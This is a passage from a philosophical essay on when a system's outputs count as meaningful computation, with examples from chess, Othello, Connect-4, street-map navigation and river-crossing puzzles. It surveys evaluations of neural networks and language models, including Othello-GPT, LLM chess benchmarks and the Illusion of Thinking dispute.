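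Chalmers then tries to repair Putnam's argument. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which has many positions and stays in whichever one someone puts it. The passing lorry would not disrupt the clock's sequence, and the dial's spare positions can stand for the states that the machine did not enter. Chalmers proves that any object with a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input.

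Chalmers concludes that machines without input are too simple to describe a mind, because each of their states has only one successor. What a machine with input does next depends on what it receives, whereas an object that only passes through a fixed series of states does the same thing whatever input it gets. Putnam accepts that a rock cannot implement a machine with inputs and outputs, since it doesn't have the right ones. He makes the weaker claim that any object with the right inputs and outputs also has the right internal states. Chalmers replies that those states must also be ones that would have changed correctly for inputs the object never received.

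Chalmers himself points out a gap even in this reply. If an object has a dial and records every input, we can use the record to assign it whatever inner states we like. Consider one machine that always prints zero and another that checks whether each number is prime before printing zero regardless of the result. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first machine counts as implementing the second. Chalmers responds by requiring that the parts of a machine's state correspond to separate parts of the object, each of which can vary independently. An object could still get around this requirement by storing everything in every part, but with three parts it would grow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger in a hundred steps. He admits that such an object is logically possible and leaves open how to exclude it.

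### What the reply adds

A cogency condition does not need all of this, because it tests only inputs and outputs. The lazy machine and the hard-working one pass or fail together, just like Dietrich's multiplier and his table of stored products. What the condition should take from Chalmers is the requirement about inputs that never came. The version in symbols asked for reasonable outputs at nearly all the steps that a system actually took. Let *out*(*c*) be the output that the system *would* give in context *c*. The stricter version is

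(*I*(*c*), *I*(*out*(*c*))) ∈ *R* for nearly all contexts *c* that the system could meet.

An interpreter cannot check all these contexts, but can choose new ones after fixing the table and see what happens.

The talking rock fails as soon as we interrupt its conversation to ask about the weather. It goes on warming in the sun as before, and the interpretation that gave it seven sentences doesn't assign a meaning to any of its further states.

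This would not satisfy Searle, who concedes that a tighter definition of computation could probably prevent walls from running WordStar, but thinks the deeper problem is that nothing is a symbol unless someone treats it as one. He may be right, but that does not make every assignment equally good. Although an observer chose table T, no observer can make the outputs true under table F.

Another way to exclude the wall is to restrict which interpretations are allowed. Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, thinks the main task is to separate standard from nonstandard ways of matching a device to an algorithm. Scheutz (1998) notes that the proof of Searle's result depends on nonstandard matchings.

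Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that, over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of a given program running on a given input, and concludes that we cannot explain feelings by the program that a system runs. This argument has some force about pain, since it is odd to suppose that whether something hurts now depends on inputs that never arrive. It has much less force against a cogency condition, because when we say that someone can add, we already make a claim about sums that nobody has asked them to do.

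A recent result about neural networks is more troubling, because it concerns predictions that succeed. Researchers who want to show that a network follows a certain algorithm look for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's steps. They then alter the activity and check whether the output changes as it should. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the map can take any form, then under mild conditions every algorithm fits every network perfectly. The paper also reports experiments with nearly perfect matches even for networks with random settings, which had not learned anything. The maps also worked on new data that had not been used to find them.

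So success with unseen cases isn't enough if the interpretation is powerful enough to compute the answers itself. Table T avoids this problem because it only lists fifteen meanings. We can use it to read 7401× as "9 − 6 = 3", but the system has to produce the 3. For neural networks and brains, it is harder to say how simple an interpretation must be. Many researchers allow only linear maps, which do little more than weight and add up the activity. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), some neuroscientists have suggested that this is still too permissive, and others that it may be unnecessarily strict.

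Dietrich's tank of water passes even with a very simple interpretation, and it would pass again with a stone that nobody had used before. Harnad can exclude the tank because he requires a symbol's shape to be arbitrary in relation to its meaning. The numeral "3" doesn't resemble the number three, whereas the water rises because of the volume it is supposed to stand for. This requirement seems sensible for computation, but it would be too strict for meaning in general, because a map or a photograph is about a place even though its shape depends on the shape of the place.

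## Legality and plausibility in games

A calculator given 2 + 3 has only one correct answer, but a chess player in the middle of a game usually has about thirty legal moves, most of them bad. An interpreter who reads a system's outputs as chess moves can therefore judge them by either of two domain standards. *Legality* is whether the rules allow a move in the current position. *Plausibility* is how sensible a legal move is, given the goal that the interpreter attributes to the player.

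A chess move is either legal or illegal, and anyone can check which in a few steps. For example, White can legally move a bishop from c1 to g5 if d2, e3 and f4 are empty, no white piece stands on g5, and the move does not leave White's king in check. Legality can also depend on earlier moves, so two boards that look identical can allow different moves. A player may not castle (move the king and a rook in one turn) if that king has already moved, even if it has since returned to its original square.

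Plausibility comes in degrees, and nobody can determine it by checking every possible continuation. Haugeland assumes an average of 31.6 options per turn, which gives about a thousand combinations each time both players have moved once. A typical game of forty moves would then have about 10¹²⁰ possibilities, and fewer than 10¹⁸ seconds have passed since the universe began. Even the best players and programs can only estimate how good most moves are.

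### A chess machine in two parts

Haugeland suggests thinking of an automatic chess player as two machines. One generates the legal moves in the current position, and the other chooses among them. He thinks the first would not be very hard to build, since even a beginner can list the legal moves. Amateurs and world champions differ only in how well they choose. The second machine cannot examine every outcome, so it has to ignore most moves and look closely at a few. If it considers three moves at each turn, looking five full moves ahead involves 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which a computer can easily handle.

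To pick those three moves, the machine uses heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Haugeland's example is "never trade a queen for a pawn." This rule sometimes fails if the aim is to find the best move, because giving up a queen is occasionally brilliant, but it cannot fail if the aim is only to avoid trading a queen for a pawn. Whether a move counts as a mistake therefore depends on what the player is supposed to achieve.

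In symbols, let *p* be the position that the interpreted context leads to, and *L*(*p*) the set of legal moves in it. A move *m* is legal if *m* ∈ *L*(*p*). For plausibility, let *v*_G(*p*, *m*) measure how well *m* serves a goal G, and let *b*_G(*p*) be the value of the best legal move. Then *m* is plausible within a margin θ if

*m* ∈ *L*(*p*) and *b*_G(*p*) − *v*_G(*p*, *m*) ≤ θ.

G appears only in the condition for plausibility, so an interpreter can tell whether a move was legal without knowing what the player was trying to do.

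### Six squares and one block

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show how much the goal matters. In this example, the squares are numbered 1 to 9 by rows. X has played on 1 and 2, O has played on 5, and it is O's turn.

| X | X | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

O has six legal moves: 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9. X threatens to complete the top row, and O cannot win this turn, so a player who wants to avoid losing has to play 3. After that, either side can hold the game to a draw. The other five moves let X win at once.

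Now suppose O is a father who wants his small daughter to win. Square 3 becomes the worst of the six moves, and the other five become sensible. Square 7 is probably the best of them, because O would then threaten to complete the diagonal 3–5–7, and his daughter would play 3 whether she was trying to finish her own row or block his diagonal. The rules and the board are the same, but the order of the moves from best to worst has almost reversed.

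The goal is therefore part of the interpretation, along with the meanings of the marks. An interpreter who chooses the goal after seeing the move can make sense of any legal move, by deciding that O wanted to win if O blocks and wanted to lose if O leaves square 3 open. The interpreter then learns nothing from the fact that a move makes sense. The goal, like the meanings of tokens, has to be fixed before the interpreter looks at the moves that will test it.

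Even then, it is harder to test whether a player is trying to lose than whether it is trying not to lose. A player who picks legal moves at random would block in this position one time in six. In ten similar positions, the probability that it would block every time is (1/6)¹⁰, or about 1 in 60 million, but the probability that it would never block is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. Ten blocks are therefore strong evidence that a player is trying not to lose, while ten failures to block are hardly any evidence that it is trying to lose. To test whether it is trying to lose, an interpreter needs positions in which only one or two moves lose.

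### Legal by luck

It is also worth asking how often a system would make legal chess moves by accident. Suppose a device prints two different squares, and we read them as the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to. There are 64 × 63 = 4,032 such pairs. If about 32 of them are legal in a typical position, a device that picks pairs at random makes a legal move 32/4,032 of the time, or 0.8%. It makes forty legal moves in a row with a probability of

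(32/4,032)⁴⁰ = (1/126)⁴⁰ ≈ 1/10⁸⁴.

Luck is not a plausible explanation of forty legal moves in a row. A device could easily beat random guessing without knowing anything about the position, by excluding moves that no piece can make, such as a1 to b4. Only 1,792 of the 4,032 pairs of squares match the way some piece moves. A device that picked at random among those would make a legal move one time in 56, but its chance of making forty in a row would still be only about 1 in 10⁷⁰. A more serious worry is that a device might have stored the first dozen moves of many games, since these recur from one game to the next. It could then play legally for some time without keeping track of the board.

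### The random mover and the hurried grandmaster

A program that picks legal moves at random never makes an illegal move, but it will leave its queen where a pawn can take it. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) uses such a player as a lower bound, and describes its play as what we would expect from knowledge of the rules without any strategic or tactical ability.

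The record of a program that picks legal chess moves at random seems to support the claims that its outputs are chess moves and that something in it keeps track of the position, but not that it wants to win. Dennett predicted a chess computer's next move by asking what a rational player would do. This method is useless against the random mover because each of its thirty or so legal moves is equally likely.

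The opposite case is a strong player who sometimes moves illegally. *Blunders and bad luck* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how grandmaster Abhimanyu Mishra lost a nearly won endgame in the Global Chess League. With about three seconds left, he promoted a pawn to a queen but put the queen on e1 instead of f1, leaving two pieces on one square. The penalty took two seconds off his clock, and he ran out of time.

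We would still say that Mishra was playing chess. His other moves were legal, and the illegal one was a near miss, because we can say exactly which legal move he was trying to make and why it was good. Similarly, if a player's illegal moves would all have been legal with one pawn a square further back, we can reasonably say that the player has misremembered where the pawn is. But if the illegal moves look like random pairs of squares, we have less reason to read them as chess moves at all.

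### How to measure it

Testing legality requires positions that the system has not seen before and a program that checks moves against the rules. Testing plausibility also requires an estimate of how good each move is, usually from a chess engine (a program built to play chess well), such as the popular Stockfish. Engines typically score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, convert these scores into a percentage chance of winning, using a formula from the chess website Lichess:

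Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1).

They then compare the player's winning chance before and after each move. A fall of at least 10 points is an inaccuracy, at least 20 a mistake and at least 30 a blunder.

In an even position, the chance of winning is 50%. Losing a pawn for nothing lowers it to about 41%, which isn't quite an inaccuracy. Losing a queen, worth about nine pawns, lowers it to about 3.5%, which is a clear blunder. But if a player is already twenty pawns ahead, giving away a queen lowers the chance only from 99.9% to 98.3%. This counts as good play under the formula because the assumed goal is to win the game, not to keep one's pieces. An engine's rating of a move therefore always depends on an assumption about what the player wants.

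### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment on legality used a simpler game, Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. The last few moves are not enough to determine whether the next one is legal because, as *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, legality depends on the discs across the entire board. A single disc may have changed colour several times since a player placed it.

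Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. The training data did not include the rules or the board. Each square was represented by one of sixty arbitrary words, with no indication that the squares form a grid. They trained one version on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. They then gave each version the beginnings of games that were not in its training data and checked whether its top choice for the next move was legal.

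The version trained on synthetic games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the championship version 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, although none of the test sequences were in its training data. Some boards in the excluded games can also arise from other openings, but the network's input consists only of lists of moves.

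The synthetic version is close to a random legal mover. Its training games contained no strategy, so we have no reason to expect any in its moves. The championship version learned from better examples but broke the rules far more often. That may be because it trained on far fewer games, so we can't infer that learning strategy made it worse at the rules. Still, the two versions show that a low rate of illegal moves isn't a sign of skill.

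Li and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that predicts the colour of each square from the network's internal activity. At its best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong in the synthetic version, but about 26% in a network with random settings. As we saw, a flexible enough map can find nearly any algorithm in any network. The much higher error in the random network suggests that this probe was not flexible enough to work out the board by itself.

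The researchers then altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on that board. They counted each legal move it left out and each illegal move it included as an error. In 1,000 positions that could arise in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. In another 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to a crow that calls out legal moves. Someone rearranges the position while the crow is away, and when it returns, it calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement. It would be hard to deny that the crow was relying on the arrangement.

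A cogency condition covers contexts that nobody has tried. If the network's choices depend on something that works like a board, we have reason to expect legal moves in those contexts too.

### Legal turns on an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that counting legal next moves can make a system look much better than it is. Their example is a simplified game of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random every time makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, although it ignores all previous moves.

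They propose two further tests, which we can try on a board three discs high. A system passes the first, *compression*, if it treats two histories the same way when they lead to the same position. For example, playing column 1 and then column 2 leaves the same number of discs in each column as playing 2 and then 1, so any series of moves that is legal after one history is legal after the other.

The second test, *distinction*, uses histories that lead to different positions. After 1, 1 there is room for one more disc in column 1, and after 1, 2 there is room for two. All seven columns are open in both cases, so we have to look two moves ahead to see whether a system distinguishes the positions. Playing 1, 1 next is legal in the second position but not in the first. The program that picks columns at random treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test but fails the distinction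 test.

The main experiment of Vafa and colleagues used a street map of Manhattan instead of a game board. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks on routes, each with a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks. In the results below, 1 is a perfect score. The last column gives recall, the share of truly distinguishing series of turns that the network also treated as distinguishing.

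| Training routes | Next turn legal | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random wanderings | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The first network also performed well. In 97% of tests, it found the shortest route between two points it had not seen paired before. But it usually failed to treat two routes to the same corner as equivalent.

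Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. For the network trained on random walks, the map had streets with impossible orientations and streets that would have to pass over others. A few random errors in copying a good map don't seem to explain these flaws. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's, the map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one.

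The failures mattered when the networks had to handle detours. The experimenters sometimes replaced a network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving some way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the first network's routes were valid. That fell to 66% when the experimenters replaced 1% of the turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random wanderings produced valid routes 93% of the time even when they replaced half the turns.

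I don't think these results are a counterexample to the use of legality as a cogency condition, though they look like one. Vafa and colleagues prove that a system recovers the true map if, after every possible history, it allows exactly the legal next turns. A long legal route is a series of legal single turns, so a system that is always right about the next turn is also right about the route. The problem comes from "nearly all", because a network can be right in nearly all the contexts a tester chooses and still fail badly in contexts that a single detour would produce. The first network would have failed the stricter version of the cogency condition, which covers contexts the system *could* meet.

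The tests also require a system never to rule out a legal turn, but a driver who never considers turning down a certain street breaks no rule. A network that fails the compression test may only have treated a legal turn as unlikely after one history and not after the other.

### What did Othello-GPT keep track of?

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction. The championship version scored 0.00 and 0.27.

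The second pair of scores can be questioned because it depends on a threshold. A network never gives any move a probability of exactly zero, so the tests count a move as allowed only if its probability is above some threshold, here 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this kind of threshold as sensitive and proposes a method that does without it. The problem is greater for the championship version, because experts avoid weak moves. A network that imitates them should rate many legal moves as unlikely, so a small change around 1% can make it fail.

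The detour test does not have this problem, and its result was similar. When the championship version chose all its own moves, every game was legal. When the experimenters replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, 66% of games stayed legal, and when they replaced 10%, only 5% of games did. The synthetic version stayed at 97% or above however many moves they replaced.

The perfect score without detours is surprising. Li's team had found that the championship version chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. If errors were equally likely at every move, only about 4% of sixty-move games would be free of them. The network probably keeps to familiar positions when it picks its own moves, and makes errors when someone else's choices lead it to unfamiliar ones. We can learn very little about legality by letting a system play against itself.

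Li's team had found that only a nonlinear probe could read the board from inside the network, but later studies found a simpler, linear representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several of them. Linear probes work better when they classify a disc by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than by whether it is black or white. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that linear probes can also separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs and moving out of turn.

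Others doubt that these findings show that the networks represent the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave networks trained on Othello a small amount of further training on new tasks. In one task, they assigned each board a 0 or a 1 at random and checked whether a network extended the labels consistently, giving the same label to different games that led to the same position. The networks did this poorly and tended to group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a board with some discs wrong but exactly the right legal moves.

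This is roughly what we should expect from a system that has only had to produce legal moves. If the colour of a corner disc doesn't affect which moves are legal now, a mistake about it does no harm. The colour may matter ten moves later, but the network receives the whole list of moves again each time and can work it out then. I think the synthetic version meets a cogency condition for legal Othello about as well as any system could. We can't tell from its legal moves whether it represents the whole board or only as much of it as the next move requires.

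*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) uses a slightly longer test, asking language models for two moves in a row. The paper presents this as a way to see how well they understand strategy. But both moves can be legal and still aimless, so a test of strategy would have to measure how good the moves are.

### Language models at the chessboard

General language models have had more trouble with chess. Kolasani and colleagues had 44 of them play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. They designed the test to depend on strategy as little as possible, and a model could request the list of legal moves at any time. Even so, models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won only 0.7% of their games on average. They lost 71.9% of games because they failed to give a valid instruction within the allotted attempts. Reasoning models won 45.4%,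 and one of them, OpenAI's o3 at its medium setting, won every game.

Giving the model a list of legal moves changes what such a test measures. In Haugeland's terms, the testers have supplied the first machine, and the model only has to be the second. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that Qwen3-8B-Chess made illegal moves 0.2% of the time with the list and 30.7% without it. The first figure shows only that the model can copy a move from a list, so we need the second to judge whether it keeps to the rules of chess.

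Testers also have to decide what to do with an answer that isn't a move. In one set of *ChessArena* games that o3 played without the list, the testing program could not read 51.1% of its answers, and only 1.6% were readable but illegal. Its readable moves were often very good. o3's main failing was in how it wrote its moves down, so adding the two figures together would wrongly suggest that it breaks the rules of chess more than half the time. *Game Arena* (2026), which tested leading models as of February 2026, counts illegal and badly written moves together as reasons for a forced retry.

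Allowing retries can hide how often a model gives invalid moves. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) measures how often models give a valid move, but under some conditions a model fails only if all ten of its answers are invalid. If each attempt were independent and had a 50% chance of being valid, the model would fail in only about one in a thousand positions.

These models can also play legally without playing plausibly. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) reports that further training raised one model's rate of legal moves from 38% to 61% and stopped it from announcing checkmates that were not there, but the paper explicitly makes no claim that the model played stronger chess. Kolasani and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini chose the engine's top move 4.1% of the time. Picking at random from 32 legal moves would do so about 3% of the time, so by this measure the model was hardly better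 than chance. It also blundered on 31.3% of its turns. The reasoning model o4-mini, at its medium setting, found the best move 19.5% of the time and blundered on 4.2% of its turns.

More recent models do much better. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) tested models on two sets of positions, one of puzzles and one from ordinary human games. A leading Gemini model's first move avoided a mistake in 82.5% of one set and 89.0% of the other, and a specialised model, QUEEN, did even better.

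Some models can talk about chess far better than they play it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1-mini and Kimi-K2 made legal moves only about half the time, while several other models often gave fluent explanations with illegal or unreadable moves. Asking for more calculation made the explanations longer but did not consistently make the moves more legal. An interpreter who judged only the explanations, as conversation, might well find that they made sense, but the same system's moves would fail a cogency condition for chess. Whether a system meets a cogency condition can therefore depend on which of its outputs the interpretation covers.

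A legality test can also give the system a position that breaks the rules. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a set of 500 impossible positions, such as boards with two white kings or no black king. The model is instructed to check each position and refuse to evaluate illegal ones. If it gives a numerical evaluation, it fails, even if it also names the violation, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did once. A system could make legal moves in every ordinary game and still fail this test. According to *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, Haugeland later distinguished the skill of playing by the rules from the skill of telling whether what happens on the board follows them.

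## Truth, validity and consistency in arithmetic and problem solving

An equation is true or false, unlike a chess move, which is legal or illegal, so truth can be the domain standard for a system that outputs equations. This makes arithmetic unusual, because a designer can sometimes prove that a machine's outputs will make sense before it prints any.

### Truth that takes care of itself

Haugeland considers formal systems in which every move adds a token to the ones already there, as in school algebra. Under an interpretation, each complete token makes a claim, which is true or false. The rules are *truth-preserving* if they never let anyone add a false token to a position whose tokens are all true. In symbols, let *P* be a position and *b* a token that the rules allow someone to add to it. The rules preserve truth under an interpretation *I* if, for every such *P* and *b*,

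if every token in *P* is true under *I*, then *b* is true under *I*.

Haugeland writes that "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". To see why, suppose the tokens in the starting position (the axioms and anything else given) are all true. Then the first token added is true, so the position still contains only true tokens. The second token added is therefore true as well, and so on for any number of moves.

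A machine can solve an equation by applying syntactic rules. Given 2*x* + 3 = 11, it can subtract 3 from both sides to get 2*x* = 8, then halve both sides to get *x* = 4. Any number that makes the first equation true also makes the last one true. Haugeland uses Dennett's term *semantic engine* for an automatic formal system whose symbol manipulations make sense in this way when interpreted.

We saw with the street maps that a system can pass in the contexts a tester chooses and fail in others. A proof that a machine's rules preserve truth covers every output it could produce, as long as the machine follows them.

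The proof depends on the rules being right. The rule "Cancel any factor that appears on both sides" leads from 0 × 2 = 0 × 5 to 2 = 5, so a machine could follow it perfectly and print falsehoods. The proof also depends on the interpretation. A rule that swaps the numbers on either side of a sign preserves truth if the sign means plus, but if it means minus, the rule leads from 8 − 3 = 5 to 3 − 8 = 5.

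Haugeland regards logic and mathematics as an especially easy case because truth is ultimately all that matters about what their outputs mean. We could recognise the good interpretation of his "arithmetic salad" just by checking whether the equations came out true. People, he writes, are "both less and much more than automatic truth-preservers". He asks what property the rules of a more ambitious system would have to preserve and suggests, half-jokingly, "nonasininity".

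Even in arithmetic, truth is not always enough. A machine that prints 1 = 1, 2 = 2, 3 = 3 and so on prints only true statements but never solves an equation. We also often want to judge an answer without knowing whether the information it is based on is true. If someone says that a train travels at 60 kilometres an hour and asks how far it goes in two hours, the answer should be 120 kilometres, even if the train actually travels at 50. The step from the speed to the distance is *valid*, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

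### Three missionaries and three cannibals

Nobody supposes that the givens of a puzzle are true. For example, three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river from left to right in a boat that holds two people and cannot cross empty. If there are any missionaries on a bank, the cannibals there must not outnumber them. How can everyone get across?

Suppose a system first sends two missionaries across. That leaves one missionary with three cannibals on the left bank, which the puzzle forbids. Now suppose it instead sends two cannibals across, brings the same two back, and keeps repeating this. It never breaks a rule, but it makes no progress toward getting everyone across.

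An output is *consistent* if it is compatible with the givens of the problem and with the system's other outputs. It is *correct* if it does what the problem asked. A step makes *progress* if it reduces the minimum number of steps left to reach the goal. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, sending two missionaries first is inconsistent with the givens. Ferrying the same cannibals back and forth is consistent but makes no lasting progress. The following plan, where M is a missionary and C is a cannibal, is consistent at every step and ends correctly.

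| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC, to the right | MMMC | CC |
| 2 | C, to the left | MMMCC | C |
| 3 | CC, to the right | MMM | CCC |
| 4 | C, to the left | MMMC | CC |
| 5 | MM, to the right | MC | MMCC |
| 6 | MC, to the left | MMCC | MC |
| 7 | MM, to the right | CC | MMMC |
| 8 | C, to the left | CCC | MMM |
| 9 | CC, to the right | C | MMMCC |
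| 10 | C, to the left | CC | MMMC |
| 11 | CC, to the right | nobody | MMMCCC |

No plan takes fewer than eleven crossings. Crossing 6 makes progress because it reduces the number of crossings still needed from six to five, even though it takes two people back and leaves only two on the right bank. An interpreter who measured progress by counting people on the right bank would mistake this necessary step for a setback.

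Like the random chess player, a system that chose at random among the permitted crossings would never break a rule, but it would have only a 1 in 1,728 chance of solving the puzzle in eleven crossings.

Haugeland treats consistency and problem solving as parts of rationality, which he considers an important factor in making sense. A rational system should be able to solve fairly simple problems and should tend to remove incompatibilities among its tokens, for example by giving one of them up.

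### Setting the test

A short program can check a plan by keeping track of who is on each bank. For each crossing, it checks that the boat carries one or two people, that they were on the same bank as the boat, and that no missionaries are outnumbered afterwards. At the end, it checks that the left bank is empty.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, express these requirements in a general form. Let *s*ₜ be the position at step *t*, *a*ₜ the move made there, and *G* the set of positions that count as reaching the goal. *V* is 1 for a permitted move and 0 for any other. A plan of *T* moves is a solution if

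*V*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = 1 for every step *t*, and the position after the last move is in *G*.

The part about *V* tests consistency with the givens, and the part about *G* tests whether the plan reaches the goal. Recording the two results separately is useful because a single mark for the whole plan can't distinguish the plan in which two cannibals go back and forth from the one in which two missionaries leave a colleague in danger.

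A checker can learn more if the system also has to write down the position after each move, as *LEAD* (2026) requires of language models in two other puzzles. Suppose a system sends two cannibals across but records only one on the right bank. The move was fine, but the record contradicts it. If the system instead records the position correctly and then sends two missionaries across, it has kept track of the puzzle but chosen a bad move.

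A plan that passes the checker may still come from memory, since the puzzle and its solution are well known. We could test this by giving the system a puzzle with the same structure in different words. Haugeland calls two formal systems formally equivalent if their positions correspond one to one, their starting positions correspond, and every move in one has a corresponding move in the other. We could replace the missionaries with white counters, the cannibals with black counters and the banks with two trays. A system that solved only the version with missionaries would probably be relying on the familiar words. But people also fail to recognise equivalent puzzles, as Haugeland showed with dominoes, so one failure on the counter version would not prove that the original solution was memorised.

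Another way is to keep a problem's wording but change a given fact so that the answer should change. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) does this with a puzzle about four people whose boat can carry only 100 kilograms. The altered version raises the limit to 300 kilograms. The people and their supplies weigh 290 kilograms in total, so they can all cross at once. Claude 3.5, an AI model from Anthropic, added up the weights correctly and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote that they could not all cross at once because the boat could carry only 300 kilograms, and answered that they needed five crossings.

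The model's five-crossing plan never overloads the boat and gets everyone across, so a checker that looked only at the moves would pass it. The answer is still wrong because the question asked for the *minimum* number of crossings, and the model's reason for answering five contradicts the sum it had just done.

*GIM* (2026), a collection of test problems for language models, includes a harder version of the old puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. The traveller weighs 60 kilograms and the raft holds 70, but the traveller has a dove that provides 5 kilograms of lift when held. The traditional answer is seven crossings. With the dove, it can be done in three, because the traveller can take the goat over, come back, and then take the wolf and the cabbage together. Four leading models, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored an average of 0.796 out of 1 on this problem. The marking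 gives partial credit, so we can't tell from the average how many of them got the right answer.

A tester can also set a problem that has no solution. With four missionaries, four cannibals and a boat for two, every plan breaks a rule or leaves someone behind, so the only correct response is that it can't be done. A system that presents a finished plan has probably lost track of something, and the checker can find the crossing where it happened. Such problems are useful only if the tester knows they have no solution, as a well-known experiment at Apple demonstrated.

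### *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, tests whether models trained to reason step by step have a general ability to solve problems. It uses puzzles instead of the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the answers to those tests in training, and because a puzzle can be made larger without changing its rules.

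One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Another was a river crossing for *n* actors and their *n* agents, in which no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

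The forum post *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* treats the actors and agents river crossing as the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The two are closely related, with agents in place of missionaries and actors in place of cannibals, but they are not formally equivalent, because a missionary may share a bank with any cannibal, whereas an agent may not be alone with someone else's actor. Any solution for the actors and agents also works for the missionaries and cannibals, but the reverse is not always true.

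Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator. An answer counted as a success only if all its moves were permitted and it reached the goal. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed almost completely on large ones.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved the Tower of Hanoi 18.2% of the time with eight discs and hardly ever with nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, almost always solved it with five discs, which takes 31 moves. But Claude failed the river crossing puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which takes only eleven crossings, and made errors as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few larger river crossing puzzles in training.

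They also gave the models a procedure for solving two of the puzzles, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. This is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure determines every move. A semantic engine's rules are built into the way it works, but a model that reads a procedure in its instructions can still fail to follow it. The result is less surprising for the other puzzle, Checker Jumping, because the procedure still required the models to search by trying possible moves and backing out of dead ends.

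### A standard that nobody could meet

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Shojaee and colleagues, pointed out an error in their river-crossing test. They had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and scored every answer to those puzzles as a failure. Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with writing most of the reply.

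The mistake was in the cogency condition's domain standard. It accepted no output, so every system had to fail, just as every system passes when the standard accepts every output. A model that printed a forbidden crossing and a model that correctly explained why the puzzle was impossible would both have received zero. Lawsen writes that models scored zero for recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but he doesn't quote any answers in which they did so.

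In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues kept only river crossings with fewer than six pairs. They argue that their main finding still holds because the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle has a solution, so the scoring error can't explain those failures.

Lawsen also objected that the solutions to large Tower of Hanoi puzzles are very long, and that models sometimes choose to stop. He quotes one: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." When he asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they did very well, though he ran only a few trials. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, similarly blame the experimental set-up for the apparent limit.

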